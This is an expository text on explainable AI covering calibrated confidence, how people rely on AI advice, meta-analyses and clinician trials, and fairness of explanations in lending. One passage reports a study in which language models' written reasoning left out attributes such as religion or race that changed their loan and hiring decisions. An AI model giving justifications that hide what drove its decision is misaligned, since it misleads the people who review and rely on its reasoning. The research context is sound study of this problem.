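To follow such a rule, the model needs a truthful probability that its answer is right. Users can ask it to state one, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. A stated percentage is easier to get, but the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, and only a comparison with outcomes can show whether it is reliable. Developers can check this as with the loans, by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

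Public comparisons of models often don't check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, uses a standard prompt that asks each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but Artificial Analysis reports only the share of correct answers, overall and for each half of the test.

Guessing rates cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because a model can guess often and still be calibrated. Fable 5.2 gave 91 full answers, of which 79 (about 87%) were correct. If it had given each of them a confidence of 87%, its probabilities would have been right on average, even with a hallucination rate of about 57%. They also would not have helped users tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

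### Why a probability cannot stand in for a reason

A calibrated probability describes a group. If the model gives the refused applicant a 60% chance of repaying, about 60 in 100 people given that probability repay. The figure does not show whether the cause is debt, income or the address. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" classified 94% of the test posts correctly. If it had stated 94% for every post, its probabilities would have been calibrated on those posts, but they would not have shown that it was ignoring what the posts were about.

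A faithful explanation can also come with an inaccurate probability. In the table of 1,000 loans, the lender could read every reason from the formula, and the model's estimate for the middle group would still have been 10 percentage points too high. Correcting that estimate from 80% to 70% changed none of the reasons.

A loan officer can use both an explanation and a probability. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and the explanation lists a short time at the current address as a factor against them. The officer knows that the applicant has just moved to take a permanent job at the hospital, which isn't on the form. From the explanation, the officer can see that the new job is relevant and gives grounds for treating the case as an exception. The probability shows that the case is borderline rather than hopeless, and how much risk the lender would be taking if the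 officer is wrong to make an exception.

The explanation can also show where to check the probabilities. If attributions show that the number of years at an address decides many cases, the lender should test calibration separately for people who have just moved. This test would find the newcomers who were given a probability of 70% when it should have been 50%.

Self-explanations make it easy to confuse confidence in a decision with confidence in the explanation for it. When a language model writes that it is 90% sure the lender should refuse the loan because the debt is too high, the 90% is at best the chance that refusal is the right decision. The lender would have to use a test of faithfulness to estimate the chance that the debt led the model to its answer.

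## Whether users can tell when to trust an output

A loan officer who has a model's decision, a probability and a list of reasons still has to choose whether to follow the decision. If the model is wrong about one applicant in five, the officer should override it on that one and follow it on the other four. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Developers hope that explanations will prevent both, because the officer might see that the reason given for a wrong decision is bad.

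### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Increasing users' trust in a system helps only if they trust it too little. An officer who overrides half of the model's correct decisions would do better with more trust, but one who already accepts nearly all of its decisions would miss more errors.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, such as one asking how strongly people agree that the system is competent. The answers describe people's attitude to the system as a whole, but appropriate reliance depends on what they do in each case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. They point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having judged its advice, and that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust.

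Ratings can even be misleading. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A developer who relied on a questionnaire would have chosen a worse design.

### Agreement and recovery

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure reliance with two rates. Agreement is how often people give the AI's answer when it is right. Recovery is how often they reject the AI's answer and give the right one when the AI is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is p, the accuracy of the person and the AI together is

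$$\text{team accuracy} = p \times \text{agreement} + (1-p) \times \text{recovery}$$

In one of their experiments, students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read the AI's explanations had an agreement rate of 89.2% and a recovery rate of 47.5%:

$$0.6 \times 0.892 + 0.4 \times 0.475 = 0.725$$

They therefore got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

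People do better than the AI alone only if the wrong answers they correct outnumber the right answers they reject. If they caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates, the students would have improved on any AI less than about 81% accurate. With a 95% accurate AI, they would have scored 87%, worse than if they had copied every answer. To avoid this while still catching 47.5% of its errors, they could have rejected no more than 2.5% of its right answers. People may well behave differently with a better AI, but they would have very little room for mistaken overrides.

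Users with the same accuracy can differ in how they rely on a model. Suppose two loan officers review 100 old files with known outcomes, and the model was right about 80 of them. One officer follows the model every time and gets 80 right. The other follows it on 72 of the 80 it got right and overrides it on 8 of the 20 it got wrong, and so also gets 80 right. The first officer needs help noticing the model's errors, while the second already notices some but also mistakes some correct outputs for errors.

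Both rates have limits. When a task has four or eight choices, a person who rejects a wrong output still has to find the right answer, so the recovery rate partly measures skill at the task. This problem doesn't arise with only two choices, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. The agreement rate also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help.

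Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed deal with this by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures come closer to showing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but having to commit to an answer first may make people more careful than they would be at work.

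### What explanations add on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was a first attempt to combine the results of the experiments. People made better decisions with explained AI advice than with no advice, but not detectably better than when they saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated this with three times as many articles. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary between participants. People who had an AI's answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants), but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of the answers. Compared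 with people who saw the AI's answers without explanations, the advantage was only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 would move an average person to about the 70th percentile, and a gain of 0.09 to about the 54th.

The overall gain of 0.09 from explanations is probably an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the danger that its design or reporting distorted the result. Researchers often did not explain how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants afterwards. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The low-risk figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

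The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. A lender therefore can't expect its officers to decide better just because it switches from one type to another.

The averages cover very different tasks, and a few unusual results account for much of the variation. Haag also left out experiments that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one, so the averages do not measure how well explanations help people learn. They also do not measure other benefits, such as whether a refused applicant understands the decision.

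A harder test is whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies and found that, on average, they do worse. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Explanations did not change this. The formula shows how such losses can happen, since a person who works with a strong AI has many right answers they could wrongly overrule and few wrong ones to correct. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people with an AI generally do better than people alone.

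Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

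No study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Still, people plausibly need feedback to learn which reasons tend to accompany wrong outputs. The loan officer can't easily learn this way, because repayments take years and refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

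Explanations can work well in some cases even if the average doesn't show it, and Cohen and colleagues found one such case. But explanations did not help in their first experiment, in which 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles with one panel missing from a pattern. The students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each of these last two steps. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for a smaller network trained on such puzzles.

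| Stage | Right answers | Average certainty (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more certain only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers had shown the same pattern when they tried to predict a language model's answers.

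A second experiment divided 100 students into groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The AI answered six of them correctly. Students without help got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw the AI's answer alone and those who also saw a text explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each choice. Recovery was lowest with the text explanations (16.2%) and highest with the probabilities (37.5%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

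The LSAT experiment had 80 students in four groups of 20. Each answered ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had got six right.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| A human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
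| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

Only the students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI. The other three groups would have scored higher by copying all its answers. Adding the AI's explanations to its answers raised accuracy by 24 points, about 16 from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The students who read the explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

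Students who saw probabilities trusted the AI slightly more than those who read the experts' explanations, but answered fewer questions correctly. The differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance, but the advantage in accuracy from the AI's explanations was far too large to be.

The groups are small, which matters most for the recovery result. Each group of twenty students had 80 chances to recover from a wrong AI answer, four per student. Students who saw the AI's explanations recovered 38 times, and those who didn't recovered 22 times. One explanation with an obvious flaw could account for much of that gap. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. All the students had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and other people may respond differently.

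The experiments can't show why explanations helped with one task and not the other, because the two tasks also used different AI models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a question about a written argument, but that readers have to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities may have been of little use on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 was poorly calibrated, often giving very high probabilities to wrong answers.

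People may also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people answered LSAT-style questions with or without a language model. In the first, those with the model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

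Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will just accept the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because their tasks were of this kind. To check an AI's explanation of its answer about a text, for example, people still had to read the text.

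Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, meaning how often people accept its wrong answers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted route instead of written directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers, which suggests that people had been choosing how much effort to make.

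The experiments support the theory well, but in a setting that suits it. Every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake, and anyone can recognise a wall. A loan explanation may contain no such mistake. If the model wrongly refuses a newcomer because of their short time at the address, a faithful attribution shows that this counted heavily against them, but not that the decision is wrong. To see that, the loan officer has to know something else, such as that the newcomer moved for a new job.

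People who cannot check an explanation may judge it by how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They scored these estimates and the models' internal probabilities by AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer receives a higher estimate than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

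The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more certain of an answer when it came with a longer explanation, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses). Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to check the reasoning. When they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

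Wording worked better than length. People gave lower estimates of an answer's accuracy when it began with "I am not sure". From the responses they had already collected, Steyvers and colleagues selected those whose wording matched the model's own probability. In this selection, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. On a question with four choices, someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. A loan officer who doubts a decision has only one alternative, and can ask for more documents before choosing it.

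### Explanations that show where the system is weak

Explanations might also help by teaching people which kinds of cases the system gets wrong. In an experiment by von Zahn and colleagues, which Koch summarises, explanations that clearly showed how the model's reasoning differed from a human's helped people decide what to delegate to an AI. By this account, an explanation is useful where it surprises the user. The officer would learn most from seeing that the model ignores a new job that any colleague would have considered.

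Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied when players in a quiz tournament relied on AI agents. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose from 16 agents, whose strengths they had to discover during play. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two agents, and then gave its final answer. Teams with a wrong answer were 12% more likely to abandon it when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In another part, the agents could answer on their own unless the team had muted them. Teams muted agents up to 30% more on topics that were hard for the agents, such as music and spatial reasoning, and eight of the nine teams gained points by muting.

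The players learned mostly from results. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it. They also learned slowly. Nearly three quarters of muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the agent had lost points. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations are associated with better results when people also get feedback.

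The players could also be misled. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs that an agent was right, but players put more trust in explanations that used quotations and resembled the wording of the question. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Over the whole tournament, however, teams missed only 3.9% of the chances to adopt a right answer and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases.

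The players were skilled and wanted to win, so the results may apply to professionals better than results from paid volunteers do. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. An agent that cited clues may have been better at the game, so better answers could account for part of the 12%.

### Making people think before they accept

Even a good explanation can't help users who don't read it, so some designers use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an output. Buçinca and colleagues tested several, such as making people wait to see the AI's explanation. These methods led people to accept fewer of the AI's outputs, both wrong and right.

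Whether that is a good trade depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a waiting period raises recovery by 10 percentage points and lowers agreement by 5. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the accuracy of users' final decisions rises by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 point. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it falls by 3.5 points. A lender could still accept this loss if undetected errors were much more harmful than mistaken overrides.

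Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few methods that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed. Feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But in 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were not experts.

Explanations can also make people think less. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. About half the participants saw SHAP explanations with the AI's advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one for about one of the twelve cars.

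After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency was directly linked to giving up fewer right answers. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were linked to giving up more right answers. Together, these harmful links were stronger than the helpful one (0.43 against 0.26).

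This account of how an honest explanation can cause over-reliance is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's beliefs about the AI's competence, and people who had already switched to the AI's answers may have rated it as more competent because they had switched. Seeing the explanations correlated only weakly with giving up right answers (about 0.1), which could be chance in a sample of this size. They recommend reminding users that the final decision is theirs and having them record a judgement before they see the explanation, but they did not test either measure.

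These accounts are compatible. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat cognitive forcing as another way to change how much effort thinking takes. The loan officer would benefit from an easy check, knowledge of the model's weak points and a habit of deciding first, but the experiments with laypeople can't show which matters most for a professional.

### Trials with clinicians

Clinicians follow bad advice from AI even though they know more about their cases than most experimental participants and so should be better at checking an explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that results depended most consistently on whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI. Wrong advice lowered their performance. Only five of the studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.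 Without data on decisions, it is hard to tell whether clinicians failed because they followed wrong advice or ignored good advice.

Ignoring good advice can be just as much of a problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much or saw it as confirming what they already believed, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

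*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trial. Each of 101 US radiologists received 20 real cases with scans and gave a diagnosis for each in their own words. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

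| Help from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the diagnosis alone. The explanation may not account for all of this gain, because GPT-4 was itself right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of the 20 cases rather than 75%. That difference is one case, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

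Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They note that the second analysis leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving doctors the output of step-by-step reasoning, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps them judge the output.

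The list of five diagnoses was meant to keep alternatives in view, as doctors normally do. But when GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list repeated it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was also wrong. For those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the figures were 25% and 31%.

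## Fairness: finding discrimination and explaining equally well to everyone

High average accuracy can hide who suffers from the remaining errors. A loan officer might correct half of the model's mistakes, and nearly all of those corrections might benefit applicants from one ethnic group. Developers concerned with fairness therefore have two goals. They can use explanations to find out whether the model discriminates, and they can try to give every group equally accurate and useful explanations. A lender may achieve one goal without the other. For example, it could accurately explain every refusal made under a discriminatory formula, or it could apply a fair formula but give one group explanations that are more often wrong.

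### Four criteria of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. Call it A, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay. Researchers often use four criteria to judge how a model treats two groups:

- **Demographic parity:** The lender approves the same share of each group, so $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=2)$.
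- **Equalised odds:** Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. In symbols, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=2)$ for y = 0 and y = 1.
- **Predictive parity:** Approved applicants from each group repay at the same rate, so $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=2)$.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** The decision about a person would be the same if they had belonged to the other group and their life had differed in whatever ways followed from that.

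Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity conflict when groups repay loans at different rates. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in group 1 and 50 in group 2 would repay. The lender satisfies equalised odds by approving, in each group, 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
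| Approved and would default | 4 | 10 |
| Share of applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The lender has broken both other criteria, and better luck with the numbers would not have helped. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people that the lender approves, and f the share of defaulters it approves, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1) = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

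If two groups have the same true positive and false positive rates but different repayment rates, the share of approved applicants who repay must differ between the groups unless the false positive rate is zero. A lender that predicted perfectly would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, but if 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, it would approve the groups at those different rates. An explanation of the model can't determine which fairness criterion should come first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing between such criteria takes a further judgement.

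The criteria also require different data. To check equalised odds, the lender would have to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it can't learn that from its records.

### A proxy in the loan formula

Suppose the lender uses the original loan formula on two equally large groups that differ only in how long people have lived at their address, which averages four years in group 1 and two years in group 2. Each year adds one point, so the average scores are 9.5 and 7.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the lender refuses about 7% of group 1 and 20% of group 2.

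The protected attribute is not an input to the formula, so a feature attribution has no entry for it. Years at address is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The lender can detect this by averaging the Shapley values within each group. Income and debt average zero in both groups, while years at address averages +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2, which accounts for the whole difference between the groups. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' groups cannot make this comparison.

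Some versions of SHAP would attribute part of the score to the protected attribute even though the formula ignores it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines f(S) as the model's average output among people who match the applicant on the features in S. Suppose the refused applicant belongs to group 2, and an auditor adds group membership to the list of features. Learning the applicant's group lowers the expected score by 1 point if the auditor does not yet know the years at address, and by nothing if they do. Averaged over the two orders in which the auditor could learn these features, group membership gets −0.5 and years at address gets −1.5 instead of −2. An auditor could easily mistake this for proof that the lender uses the protected attribute directly.

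The attribution shows where the gap comes from, but the lender needs repayment records to find out whether the penalty for recent movers is justified. If a recent move predicts default in group 1 but not in group 2, the formula underestimates group 2. If it predicts default equally well in both groups, the score may be accurate for everyone and still lead the lender to refuse nearly three times as many people from group 2. The lender then has to decide which fairness criterion matters most.

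Counterfactual fairness also depends on why the groups differ. If landlords push people in group 2 out of their homes, belonging to that group shortens their stay and lowers their score, so the formula violates the criterion. But if the lender happened to advertise to group 2 through a removal company, the gap comes from who applied, and belonging to group 2 did not shorten anyone's stay. The application forms and attributions could look identical in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a causal analysis of how people came to have those addresses.

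### Whether explanations help people correct unfair decisions

An officer who sees that a model relies on something suspicious might override its unfair decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher, with advice from an AI. The AI was right about eight of them. Its six errors all followed stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

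The researchers had trained two models, one that used words connected with the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one that used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". They picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant got the same advice. LIME highlighted the job words for one group and the gendered words for another, while a third group saw no explanation.

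Neither explanation improved accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could be due to chance. But the highlights changed how fair the AI seemed. Participants rated its fairness 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job words highlighted and 2.54 when they saw gendered words highlighted, although it made the same errors in both cases.

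The highlights also changed which errors people made. Without them, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, because participants mislabelled fewer women and more men. Highlighting job words widened it. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that people who saw gendered highlights were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw job words. But they were no better at choosing which advice to override. Half of the women the AI labelled as teachers were teachers, so people who distrusted those labels in general were right only half the time.

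Someone who judges fairness by the gap in error rates could call the gendered highlights a success. If the AI had a stronger gender bias, suspicious users might also have had more errors to correct. But the results with job words are more relevant to the loan model, because "years at address" looks like a sensible thing for a lender to ask about. A loan officer who sees it in an explanation has no obvious reason to suspect that it disadvantages one group.

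Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more hopeful result. They had 48 people make mock parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each person, they measured the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. This averaged 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with both advice and the chart.

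But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small numbers of decisions can produce large gaps by chance. Someone who gets three of four decisions right for one race and two of four for the other has a gap of 25 points. If everyone had been right 60% of the time regardless of race, the average gaps would have been about 27, 19 and 14 points. The reported figures are therefore no evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

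They also report that 63% of participants' parole refusals were correct with the chart, compared with 45% when people decided alone. Accuracy over all decisions stayed at about 60%. The change in refusal accuracy may again result from small numbers, since some people who made only eight decisions probably refused parole to one candidate or to nobody. The study's AI advice was also artificial and right exactly half the time, so participants could not have gained anything by learning when to follow it.

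### Whether language models mention the attribute that changed the answer

When a language model makes the decision, the lender can look for discrimination in its written reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether that reasoning names the attributes that affect the outcome. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests attributes that might influence decisions.
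2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of a file, one that makes the attribute more prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed. If the attribute has no effect, changes should be about as common in one direction as in the other.
5. Another model checks the reasoning in those pairs. An attribute with a significant effect counts as an unmentioned bias if at most 30% of the responses cite it as a reason.

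Researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women and five favoured applicants whose applications suggested they were Black, usually without citing gender or race. The effects were small, between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. For two applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, its explanations described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

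Models often cite such attributes. Across the three tasks, 83% of the model-attribute pairs that did not count as unmentioned biases were ruled out because the reasoning had cited the attribute. A third of the biases that did count had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift, and whether a small advantage for minority applicants is unfair depends on the fairness criterion.

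Some decisions may have changed through random variation rather than because of religion, so the 12.4% figure doesn't mean that the other 87.6% of the responses hid their true reason. The test proves an effect over 2,500 applications, but it can't show which applicants the attribute affected. It is still a better check than reading the reasoning. A lender can run it on its own files by changing a name or a pronoun, but this would not detect the proxy in the loan formula, because the years at address would stay the same.

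### Groups that get less accurate explanations

Even when a model treats everyone fairly, its explanations may describe it less accurately for some groups. Suppose the lender deducts 3 points from anyone who has been at their address for less than two years. LIME fits a smooth weighted sum to a score that jumps at two years. Group 2 averages two years at an address, so it probably has more people near the jump, where the fit is worst.

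Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences on data about income, law graduates, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. They defined fidelity as how well the explanation's simple model reproduces the black box's outputs. One of their measures is how far the worst-served group falls below the average:

$$\Delta = \max_j \big(\text{fidelity for everyone} - \text{fidelity for group } j\big)$$

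When LIME explained a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. On the income data, fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The gaps were much smaller for the neural networks on the other two datasets and for simple black boxes, which a weighted sum can match more easily. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

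SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but this does not show that its explanations were equally good for every group. Shapley values add up to the model's output by construction, so they pass any test that checks only the total, even if they divide that total in a misleading way. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as developers often do to keep explanations short. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) measured stability, consistency and sparsity as well as fidelity, and found that SHAP's explanations were more likely than those of some other methods to differ in quality between groups.

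Unequal explanations also make it harder to detect discrimination. Suppose an auditor studies a simple explanation model E in place of the black box B, and let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average of E's output minus B's output within a group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{parity gap of } E - \text{parity gap of } B = \bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_2$$

where the parity gap is the difference in approval rates between the groups. If the black box approves 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, but the explanation model approves 75% and 70%, the average errors are −5 and +10 points. The auditor sees a gap of 5 points instead of 20. The equation concerns average errors, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. An explanation can therefore be much less accurate for one group without hiding the difference in approvals.

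Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by refitting LIME's simple models with extra weight on the examples those models had got wrong. This worked for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. They also tried using the same number of training examples from each group for a decision tree that explained the whole model, but this did not reliably help.

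Similar differences occur with text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to GPT-2 and four models from the BERT family, all small by current standards. Much of their data was sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". They compared the faithfulness, stability and simplicity of the explanations for the two versions. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The gaps remained when they trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced data, so biased training data can't be the only cause.

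That is far more than chance would produce, but more than half of the combinations came from tasks in which the model had to identify the gender in the sentence. Differences were less common when it had to predict reoffending, and gender may not have caused them, because the men and women also had different records. Neither sex consistently got the worse explanations. Developers should therefore report faithfulness for each group as well as the average.

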